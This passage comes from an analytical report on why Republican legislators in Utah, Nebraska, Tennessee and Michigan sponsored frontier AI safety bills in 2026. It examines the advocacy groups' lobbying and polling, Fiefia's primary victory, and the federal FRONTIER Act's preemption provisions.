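Fiefia told Deseret News that he had also met parents whose children had formed "deep attachments" to chatbots, and a parent whose child had been talked through suicide by a chatbot. His companion chatbot bill, HB 438, drew on recommendations from Utah's AI policy office.

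Fiefia kept talking about AI after HB 286 failed, which suggests he had done more than lend his name to a lobby's bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reported that the failure had not discouraged him. According to Riccardi, when Republican activists met on a back deck that spring, they talked about water supplies, immigrant fraud and chemtrails, but Fiefia chose to start with AI. "I know it sounds like 'Doug, this is all you talk about,'" he told them.

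Both Nebraska sponsors had worked on children's use of technology in 2025. Tanya Storer sponsored the state's Parental Rights in Social Media Act, and Carolyn Bosn sponsored its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. These laws make their interest in the chatbot half of LB 1083 plausible, but neither law deals with frontier models.

The evidence from Tennessee is thinner and comes mostly from the bill's launch. Ken Yager, a former schoolteacher, said that families were telling him they worried about what AI was doing to their children. Jason Zachary spoke "as a father" and called child protection one of his highest priorities. The press release, as UCB Journal reproduced it, also warned of North Korean and Chinese hackers and of biological weapons, but neither sponsor's quotes mentioned these threats. Zachary later defended the catastrophic risk provisions in committee. PRIA's *Tennessee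 SB 1493* lists Yager as a cosponsor of another AI bill in the same legislature, which suggests he had some interest in AI beyond this bill, but not that the interest was long-standing.

Sarah Lightner's Michigan frontier bill, by contrast, had no child protection plan, so concern for children can't explain why she sponsored it. She said little about the bill in public and left much of its defense to the Secure AI Project's analyst. Outside help therefore seems to have played a larger part in her case, although it is not publicly known who first suggested the bill to her.

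None of these sponsors is known to have made a public statement about AI-enabled weapons or loss of control before the advocates became involved. Their earlier records are evidence that they distrusted technology companies and were concerned for children, but much weaker evidence that they were already interested in catastrophic risk.

### What the two groups did

The Washington Examiner reported that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee before the bills appeared. In Nebraska they hired the same firm and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March, not counting staff time. In January, Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign for the Utah Senate.

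An earlier Washington Examiner article on Utah, *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, reports that the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a Republican former speaker of the Utah House, to lobby. It also reports that Encode paid for mass texts that used its own poll results, blamed opposition to HB 286 on "an unelected White House bureaucrat," and urged people to press their representatives to support the bill.

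| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 4, 2025 | Utah's governor holds a ceremonial signing of Fiefia's Digital Choice Act |
| October 2025 | Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project registers as a lobbyist in Utah |
| By January 11, 2026 | Both groups have registered lobbyists in Nebraska |
| January 14, 2026 | Encode gives Fiefia's campaign $10,000 |
| January 15, 2026 | Storer and Bosn introduce LB 1083 in Nebraska |
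| January 19, 2026 | The Utah Legislature prints HB 286 |
| January 22, 2026 | Zachary files HB 1898 in Tennessee |

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Journal* (2026) confirms the registrations, listing both groups as clients of the firm Radcliffe Gilbertson & Brady as of January 11, four days before Storer introduced her bill. It also lists a second registered lobbyist for Encode.

The registrations look ordinary beside the others on the same list, which included lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the Nebraska Family Alliance. The firm the two groups shared had about 40 other clients, including Apple and Lincoln Public Schools, so sharing it is weak evidence that they were entangled, though the Examiner treated it as a sign of this. The poll they commissioned together in Utah is better evidence that they coordinated.

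Both sums come from the Examiner's reading of public filings. According to the State of Utah's *Financial Disclosures*, candidates must generally report each contribution within 31 days, so Fiefia's filings should show the $10,000. In Nebraska, the Legislature's *Quarterly Reports of Principals and Lobbyists* show that AARP's state branch reported spending $56,102 in all of 2024, while ACLU Nebraska reported $84,134, including $33,436 in the first quarter. By comparison, the Examiner is right that $50,000 in under three months is a considerable sum for state lobbying, but split between two groups, it is less for each than ACLU Nebraska spent in that first quarter.

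### Liberal donors and the groups' replies

Both articles stress the groups' ties to the left. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. In 2024 Encode received $125,000 from an organization in Omidyar's network and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), through which the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz gives most of his money.

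Encode's Adam Billen replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with policymakers "across both parties." He pointed out that it had supported Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. He said Encode had worked in Utah with policymakers, organizations and bereaved parents "to help craft smart policy." The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators of both parties and that public support for AI rules probably explained much of the "inbound interest" it received from elected officials. Fiefia did not respond to the Examiner.

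Two examples support Encode's claim to work with Republicans. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the office of Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, lists Encode among the supporters of her federal AI bill. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode also helped organize a letter to Congress from state lawmakers during the 2025 fight over the moratorium, and a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led the effort.

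The phrase "inbound interest" is more relevant to motive, because it implies that some legislators approached the Secure AI Project first. The spokesman named none of them, and the group has an obvious reason to describe its work that way.

Donors' politics are a poor guide to a sponsor's reasons. The Examiner quotes Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, saying that skepticism is warranted when conservatives move left "as left-wing dollars flow into their institutions." Watson wrote that about conservative organizations in 2021, years before these bills. His warning would apply to Fiefia if Fiefia's views had changed after the money arrived, but Fiefia had opposed federal limits on state AI laws since June 2025.

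The donors may tell us more about the groups' own priorities. Moskovitz's philanthropy is a major funder of AI safety work, much of which concerns catastrophic risk. That is consistent with the advocates caring most about the frontier duties and the sponsors caring most about protecting children, with each side having reason to accept the other's provisions.

### What the timing shows

The advocates plainly helped write the bills. Doris worked with Storer and Bosn on LB 1083. According to Fiefia's press release, published by Utah Policy, AI experts and child safety groups gave "extensive input" on HB 286. In December 2025, Pluribus News' *Outside groups prep AI regulation push amid tech, Trump opposition* reported that advocates were preparing model bills for the coming sessions. It is very hard to explain otherwise why legislators in three states proposed the same 10^26 threshold and definition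 of catastrophe within eight days.

The advocates also provided strategic help, including polls, text messages to voters, and lobbyists with local connections. A state legislator with a small staff and a separate full-time job could hardly have organized all of that alone.

But a group that wants a frontier law in Utah will look for a sponsor who already agrees with it. Fiefia, who had just passed a technology law and opposed the federal moratorium, was an obvious choice. The groups would have registered lobbyists, helped with the draft and donated to his campaign in the same order whether they picked him for his views or talked him into it, so the dates can't show which happened.

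The registration dates also don't show when the sponsors first took an interest. LB 1083 is too long to have been drafted in the four days between the Nebraska list and the bill's introduction, so Storer and the advocates must have been talking earlier, and either side could have started the conversation.

Encode donated to Fiefia five days before the Utah Legislature printed HB 286. He had already dropped an outside audit from the bill by the time it was printed, so the drafting was probably well advanced and the donation is unlikely to have prompted the bill. The money may still have encouraged him to keep going, even if he had reasons of his own. Encode would have had reason to help his campaign either way, since he was a reliable ally seeking a more powerful seat.

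The groups' work in California is the best test of whether they recruited unwitting Republicans. Both groups were also behind SB 53, and the Examiner notes that Encode's California policy lead used to work for Scott Wiener. Yet Wiener clearly had his own reasons for carrying the bill, since he had already fought for SB 1047 and lost. The Secure AI Project also asked for changes to the Illinois bill. The groups help write bills and find willing legislators to carry them in both Republican and Democratic states.

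Wiener spoke at length about catastrophic risk, so his stated reasons match the duties in his bill. The Republican sponsors' stated reasons match only some of the duties in theirs, so the advocates' influence may explain more of the Republican bills than of his.

### The 90 percent poll

Fiefia announced in a press release that a "staggering 90%" of Utah voters supported his bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project commissioned the poll, which Public Opinion Strategies conducted in January 2026. Neither the release nor Deseret News gives the number of respondents.

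The release describes the 90 percent as support for making developers adopt safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children." That wording describes the bill's aims but doesn't mention the fines, the cost to companies or the possibility that Utah's rules would differ from other states'. About 76 percent of voters strongly supported the requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project told the Examiner that support was 91 percent among both Republicans and Democrats.

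Other questions in the same poll drew less agreement. According to Deseret News, 78 percent wanted legislators to prioritize AI safety bills, 71 percent worried more that Utah would regulate too little than too much, and 61 percent opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. The question about Trump's order, which drew the smallest majority, comes closest to the choice Fiefia faced once the White House objected.

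Several other polls asked Utah voters about AI within a few months.

| Pollster | Who commissioned it | Date | Utah voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Opinion Strategies | Encode and the Secure AI Project | January 2026 | Not given | 90% support requiring safety protocols |
| Institute for Family Studies | Itself | December 2025 | More than 500 | 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats support states' right to regulate AI |
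| Y2 Analytics | Sutherland Institute | January 27 to February 9, 2026 | 1,147 | 73% to 87% support some regulation in each area of life except the family |
| Morning Consult | Deseret News | May 15 to 18, 2026 | 802 | Positive and negative feelings about AI fairly evenly split |

The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) is independent of the two advocacy groups, though the institute favored HB 286. The poll is useful because the institute asked its questions before Fiefia introduced the bill. Most Utah voters also supported fining AI companies in four of the five situations the poll described, and fines for harm to children and for catastrophic harm were among the most popular. This is some of the best evidence that voters cared about more than chatbots, although fining a company after a disaster is different from making it publish a plan beforehand.

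A poll by the Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank with no stake in the bill's polling, is less favorable to Fiefia. Monson (2026), in *Utah & AI*, reports that voters broadly support regulation but think parents should be most responsible for children's safety with AI, followed by technology companies and schools, with state and federal governments least responsible. Monson concludes that legislators should set general guidelines and leave parents, companies and schools to work within them. Fiefia could reply that HB 286 roughly followed this approach, because each company would have written its own plan. The Abundance Institute, which wanted parents to police their children's use of AI, could cite the same poll against him.

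The wording of a poll question affects the answer. In the institute's December poll, 70 percent of Utah voters called AI either concerning or a big threat. Five months later, Deseret News described Utahns as fairly evenly split on it, and KSL's *Utahns' love/hate relationship with artificial intelligence* noted that Republicans were among the more favorable.

National figures show a much larger gap between the parties than the commissioned Utah poll did. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey, found that roughly nine in ten Democrats but only six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement, according to Riccardi. Utah Republicans may differ from Republicans elsewhere, but the Institute for Family Studies' figure of 63 percent for Utah Republicans is close to the national one. Most Republican voters seem to favor some state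 regulation of AI. The near-unanimity in Fiefia's press release is probably due largely to a question that few people would answer no to.

### Whether voters prompted the bills

Yager gave voter demand as his reason more directly than any other sponsor. "When nine out of 10 voters say they want action," he said, he didn't need to think twice. The figure came from an Anchor Research survey of 503 likely Tennessee voters, in which 88 percent supported requiring safety protocols. The question was worded almost the same as the Utah question, and that wording is a bigger concern than the sampling error, which is about three points. In the same survey, 67 percent favored acting now instead of waiting for Congress.

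Anchor Research conducted the survey in February, after Zachary filed the bill on January 22, so the poll can't be why the sponsors took up the bill. The Examiner reports that the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a commissioned poll with similar results, very likely this one. In Utah, too, the groups' poll dates from the month Fiefia introduced a bill that was already written. In both states, the polls gave the sponsors a good argument for a decision they had already made.

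Voters were concerned about AI before the lobbyists asked about it. The Institute for Family Studies polled voters nationally in June, September and November 2025 and each time found strong opposition in both parties to blocking state AI laws. The parents Fiefia met and the religious and family groups that testified in Utah and Nebraska also had their own reasons for concern. But they were mostly concerned about children, which does little to explain why the bills include duties on weapons and cyberattacks.

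A voter can also support a rule without caring much about it. Activists at Fiefia's backyard meeting asked him several questions about technology, but one of them, a structural engineer, wondered whether AI was something to be scared of or "no so big a deal." Legislators can usually ignore weakly held positions, so voter demand better explains why these bills met so little resistance in committee than why anyone chose to write them.

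Republican principle may also have mattered. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that state efforts on AI were "fully consistent with conservative principles," according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). They mentioned young people and risks at leading AI labs. Signing a letter takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill, but criticizing a president of one's own party is politically risky, and the signers far outnumbered the few Republicans whose bills the groups had helped to write.

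### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful documents would be the sponsors' early emails and their first requests to legislative drafting staff. If Fiefia asked for a bill on catastrophic risk before he spoke to either group, recruitment can't explain HB 286. If his request came with the advocates' draft attached, his contribution was probably the child protection plan and the political work. Lightner's emails from the spring of 2025 would be especially valuable, because little else shows why she wanted safety plans and audits.

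A better poll could test voter demand. Pollsters would tell a random half of respondents only about a rule on catastrophic risk and the other half only about a rule on child safety, then present the White House's objection to both groups. If Republican support for the catastrophic risk rule stayed near 90 percent, a legislator could reasonably have acted on voters' wishes alone. If it fell below half, voter demand can't have been the reason for that part of the bill.

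A sponsor's concessions also show his priorities, provided he has a real choice. Yager gave up the frontier duties within hours of a call from the White House and kept the child safety plan, as one would expect if he cared mainly about children. But he may have thought that refusing would kill the whole bill. Fiefia never got such an offer. His response to an offer to pass only his child protection plan would show how much the other half of his bill meant to him.

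Campaign finance records could help clarify what the $10,000 was for. If Encode gave similar sums to Democrats who sponsored frontier bills, the payment to Fiefia looks like ordinary support for an ally. If it gave money only to Republicans who had not yet committed to a bill, there would be stronger evidence that it was recruiting sponsors. A list of the Republicans who turned the two groups down would also help. If those who refused had no earlier record on technology and those who agreed did, the sponsors took part because of their own views, even where the advocates wrote most of the text.

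## What sponsorship cost or gained Republicans

None of the Republicans who sponsored frontier AI safety bills got a frontier law passed, and most came into conflict with their own party's White House. Doug Fiefia's career is the main evidence on whether voters also punished them, because he is the only sponsor known to have faced a contested primary in 2026.

### Fiefia's win over Daniel McCay

On June 23, four months after the White House memo against his bill, Fiefia beat State Senator Daniel McCay in the Republican primary for Utah Senate District 18. The certified count in the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026) was 7,038 votes (69.5 percent) for Fiefia and 3,088 (30.5 percent) for McCay. The two had openly disagreed about AI, since McCay had welcomed the failure of HB 286.

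Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Fiefia made a point of attacking the political money of AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs." The best known of these super PACs, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor lighter regulation. Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reports that two AI super PACs had put $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries. Because that money went to races for Congress, it isn't evidence that anyone spent heavily against Fiefia. He also had AI money of his own, a $10,000 donation from Encode.

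The day after the primary, Fiefia attributed his victory to "listening." In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), he said the issues he had heard about most often were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online. He said that protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns," and that the country must not lose its children while winning the AI race. The article does not quote him on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If his AI work won him votes, most of them probably came from the child-safety half of it.

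### Other reasons McCay lost

McCay gave the Tribune several explanations, none of them involving AI. He said voters were angry about gas and grocery prices and blamed incumbents. He also said the legislature had cut taxes six years in a row, but in steps too small for people to notice, while property taxes were rising. He had also sponsored a bill extending about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, which is outside his district.

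Spencer Stokes, a lobbyist and political consultant, thought McCay had lost a bloc of conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, also mentioned the flag in KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*. He added that Fiefia was young, energetic and already popular with constituents in part of the Senate district, and that some voters may have wanted a change. Stokes and Cann had less at stake than a defeated candidate, who has reasons to blame the price of gas, and neither mentioned AI regulation when explaining McCay's loss.

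Other incumbents did badly that night as well, though not all of them.

| Republican primary, June 23, 2026 | Incumbent | Incumbent's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Senate District 18 | Daniel McCay | 30.5% | Lost |
| Utah Senate District 7 | Stuart Adams | 34.1% | Lost |
| US House District 2 | Blake Moore | 56.7% | Won |
| US House District 3 | Celeste Maloy | 65.7% | Won |

Adams, the Senate president, is the most useful comparison. About 66 percent of voters in his district chose one of his two challengers, nearly as large a share as voted against McCay. Adams's race was partly about a data center and not about frontier AI. He chaired the state authority that had cleared the way for Stratos, a very large and unpopular project in Box Elder County, and Cann thought Adams would have had an easy primary without it.

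Anger over data centers is a weaker explanation for McCay's defeat. His district is in Salt Lake and Utah counties, some distance from the Stratos project, and he is not reported to have had a role in approving it. The issue also had limited effect elsewhere. Karianne Lisonbee made Stratos central to her campaign against Moore, but she carried Box Elder County by 59 votes and lost the district by 13 points.

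The data center may have helped Fiefia indirectly by adding to a broader complaint about special interests. In a 2024 survey by the Utah Foundation, a nonpartisan research group, 71 percent of Utahns agreed that the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the people. A candidate who attacks billionaires' political spending benefits from that mood, even if voters don't care what an AI company puts in its safety plan. Fiefia's AI message overlapped so much with the general resentment of insiders that no one can tell from the result how much each mattered.

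Turnout was also low. In Salt Lake County, which cast 96 percent of the votes in the race, 28.9 percent of active registered Republicans in districts with a contest voted, compared with 34.9 percent statewide. If turnout in the Senate district matched the county's, about one in five of its registered Republicans voted for Fiefia. Low turnout gives more weight to people who follow politics closely and to whichever campaign is better organized. Fiefia had more than 100 volunteers over the year, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*.

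### What one race can and can't show

Fiefia won by so much that AI could have mattered to many voters without changing the result. The issue decided the race only if at least 1,976 people, or 28 percent of Fiefia's voters, chose him because of it and would otherwise have voted for McCay. If half that many did, he would still have won by about 20 points without the issue. No one has published a survey of why District 18's primary voters chose as they did.

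One race also can't show how the same candidate would have done without the issue. Fiefia had been running for the Senate since January at the latest, before he presented HB 286 to a committee, and he might have beaten McCay on hockey and the flag alone. Voters' familiarity with him is another possible cause. His House district lay entirely in Salt Lake County, so the Senate district's Utah County voters had never had him as their representative. The canvass shows that he won 67.6 percent of the vote in Utah County and 69.6 percent in Salt Lake County. Only 408 votes came from Utah County, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that being the local representative was not his main advantage.

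The result disproves the claim that defying Trump's White House on AI always ends a Republican's career, since one counterexample is enough to do so. Showing that supporting AI safety helps in Republican primaries would take more evidence, from several races between candidates who differed on AI but were otherwise similar.

In the other well-known AI race that day, Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary to Micah Lasher after Leading the Future made Bores its top target. Neither his loss nor Fiefia's win proves whether the issue is popular. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act, so New York's voters were choosing between two supporters of the same law. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that the super PAC's attacks had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin had an interest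 in that reading because Encode backs such laws.

In November, Fiefia beat Democrat A. Dane Anderson by about 55 percent to 45 percent in preliminary results. That result is even weaker evidence about the politics of AI among Republicans, because most general-election voters follow their party. After the election, he told KSL that "parents shouldn't have to fight billion-dollar companies alone" and listed his priorities as affordability, parental rights, growth and protecting children online.

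He will join the chamber that rejected his companion chatbot bill in March. Adams's defeat means the Senate will have a new president, which could help him depending on who it is.

### What the other sponsors did next

**Sarah Lightner** suffered no visible political setback in Michigan. Branch Politics' *Sarah Lightner* lists her as unopposed in the 2026 Republican primary. She was on the November ballot in a district where she had won 69.6 percent in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Sarah Lightner*. She still chaired the Judiciary Committee in August, according to Gullett (2026), *Spotlight On Representative Sarah Lightner*, a lobbying firm's profile that doesn't mention AI.

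Sarah Lightner's largest donors give little sign that AI companies or safety advocates took much interest in her. She had raised $55,649 for the cycle by mid-October, and her five largest organizational donors were beer and wine wholesalers, three insurers and a utility's employees, according to Planet Detroit's *Sarah Lightner*. An advocacy group could have given a smaller sum, but none of these five donations resembles Encode's donation to Fiefia.

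Lightner also seems to have moved on from AI. MichiganVotes' *Rep. Sarah Lightner (R-45)* lists ten bills she introduced between September 2025 and mid-January 2026, on subjects such as floor sanders' licenses, generic drugs and renaming a highway. None concerned AI. She introduced more bills later in 2026, so she may have returned to the subject, but she is not known to have announced a frontier bill for 2027. This fits the thin public record of her reasons for HB 4668 and makes a strong personal commitment to the subject less likely. It could equally mean that she saw no chance of passing an AI bill and turned to bills that could pass.

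**Tanya Storer** continued to pursue AI legislation in Nebraska. On March 24, the day her rewritten bill, LB 1083, reached floor debate without its frontier duties, she introduced the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Resolution 421* (2026) with Carolyn Bosn and seven other senators. It proposes a study of state and federal AI laws between sessions to help develop "future Nebraska legislation." The resolution describes LB 1083 as Storer first wrote it, with safety plans and reports to the attorney general, and omits the chatbot rules that replaced them.

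That is some of the best evidence that she cared about the frontier half of her bill. Her testimony had started with the deaths of two teenagers, but the resolution's title mentions only "risks to public safety." Its text also covers children and often puts them first. But a legislator gives up very little by proposing a study, and studies are a common way to set a subject aside politely. LegiScan shows that the resolution went to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee, which had struck her frontier duties from LB 1083. No hearing or report had come to light by December.

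Storer did not have to defend any of this to voters, because Nebraska elects senators from odd-numbered districts, like hers, in presidential years. Demand for a new bill in the state also seems to center on children. In June, Nebraska advocacy groups called for stronger protections next session for children who use AI and social media (Kleiber, 2026, *Advocacy groups call for 'commonsense guardrails' for children using AI, social media*).

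In Tennessee, **Ken Yager** had already accepted the White House's cuts, so his case can't show what would have happened to him if he had refused. His Senate colleagues were still willing to pass the other AI bill he had cosponsored, SB 1493, which they approved 27 to 0 on April 23, according to PRIA, a day before his own bill died. Neither he nor Jason Zachary is known to have announced a frontier bill for 2027. If they don't return to the subject, that will strengthen the impression that their goal was child safety and that the frontier duties came from the advocates' draft.

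These sponsors' known losses were legislative. They used scarce time, and in Storer's case a priority designation, on bills that failed. That may deter their colleagues more than fear of a primary challenge does, because most state legislators have safe seats and only a few chances a year to pass a bill.

### Fiefia's plans for 2027

Fiefia is the only one of them who has said he will try again. At a Washington conference on December 1, he said he would reintroduce his bill in the coming session (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). It would again require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

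The new bill may be stricter than the old one. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering making outside audits mandatory, a requirement he had dropped before introducing HB 286. They were also discussing how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and how to do all this without expanding government. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, replied that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. He suggested building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His objection is reasonable, because without an agreed standard an auditor can only check whether a company followed its own plan.

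Fiefia also said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is in some tension with his own bill, half of which imposes state duties covering those catastrophic risks. It is also close to the division that Kirk Cullimore and the White House had argued for in opposing him. The most likely explanation is that he sees a state frontier law as a stopgap, since he also argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not. If so, he might give up the public safety plan in exchange for a federal one, but he would fight for the child protection plan.

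### Republican calls for federal rules

By September, two of Utah's most prominent Republicans were asking Congress to act on AI. On September 14, Governor Spencer Cox called on Congress to set guardrails for developing advanced models (KSL, *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*). His proposals included whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Other Republican governors had joined Democrats in urging federal action.

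Two days later, Deseret News' *John Curtis breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reported that John Curtis, a Republican US senator from Utah, wanted swift hearings with AI executives. Hearings don't commit Congress to anything, so Curtis's request is much weaker support for frontier duties than Cox's.

Cox had changed his position considerably on what to regulate. In February he had distinguished developing models from selling harmful chatbots to children, but his September proposals covered development itself. However, he addressed them to Congress, whereas in February he had said that regulation should be left to the states. The proposals are therefore good evidence that a leading Republican accepts duties like those in Fiefia's bill, but they give little reason to think he would sign a Utah law imposing them.

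Republican state legislators still had other reasons to resist Congress. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, a draft US House bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court." The total doesn't separate Republicans from Democrats. It also doesn't measure support for frontier safety, because a legislator whose only AI law punishes deepfakes would have had the same reason to sign. Fiefia repeated the objection in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith attributes the freeze to a "Frontier AI Act," but it comes from the earlier draft that the letter opposed.

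President Trump gave Republican sponsors little support. On the day Cox spoke, Trump said the country already had the guardrails it needed to regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Gehrke reports that Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said the only safeguard needed was a "high IQ" president.

Trump's tone was milder in November, but his position was unclear. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Some in the administration could see a law that makes companies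 publish their own safety plans as a guardrail, while others could see it as robust regulation. Trump did not withdraw the White House's objections to state bills in either remark.

### The FRONTIER Act

The clearest sign of change came on July 23, when U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill's five original cosponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

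The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, maintain a risk management plan, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties would vary with a developer's size, and coverage would depend partly on how much a company invests in AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as in California's law and Fiefia's bill. The federal bill would require more auditing than HB 286 did, and it goes well beyond the White House's recommendations to Congress.

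Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and give developers clear rules. Franklin stressed that it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spared start-ups, an argument Storer and Bores had both made for their own bills. Neither Obernolte nor Franklin mentioned children in his published remarks. Republicans can evidently make a case for frontier rules without mentioning children, at least in Congress, where a sponsor doesn't need an exception from Trump's executive order.

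In exchange, states would lose the power to do the same thing. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers, while a savings clause would preserve state rules that protect minors. These provisions would affect the bill Fiefia plans to bring back roughly as follows.

| Part of a Utah bill | Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
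|---|---|
| Public safety plan and risk summaries | Barred |
| Reports of frontier safety incidents | Barred |
| Mandatory audits | Barred |
| Whistleblower protection | Unclear, since section 9(b)'s three subjects don't plainly include it |
| Child protection plan | Probably allowed |

The same would happen to much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. That may be a good trade for a Republican who wants developers to have these duties and doesn't mind who enforces them, because the federal law would cover all fifty states. But it is a bad one for anyone who expects weak federal enforcement, or who agrees with Fiefia that states should be able to respond quickly as the technology changes.

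The cosponsors may disagree on this point. On November 19, Trahan published a section-by-section outline that would let more protective state laws stand, which is nearly the opposite of section 9(b). With that change, the federal duties would be a minimum, and Utah could add to them. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly argued at the December conference that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

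The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had judged Congress unlikely to act on AI safety before the midterms. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. When Utah's legislature meets later that month, Fiefia can tell his colleagues that a Republican congressman has proposed much the same duties, but they can answer that Utah should wait for Congress to adopt them.
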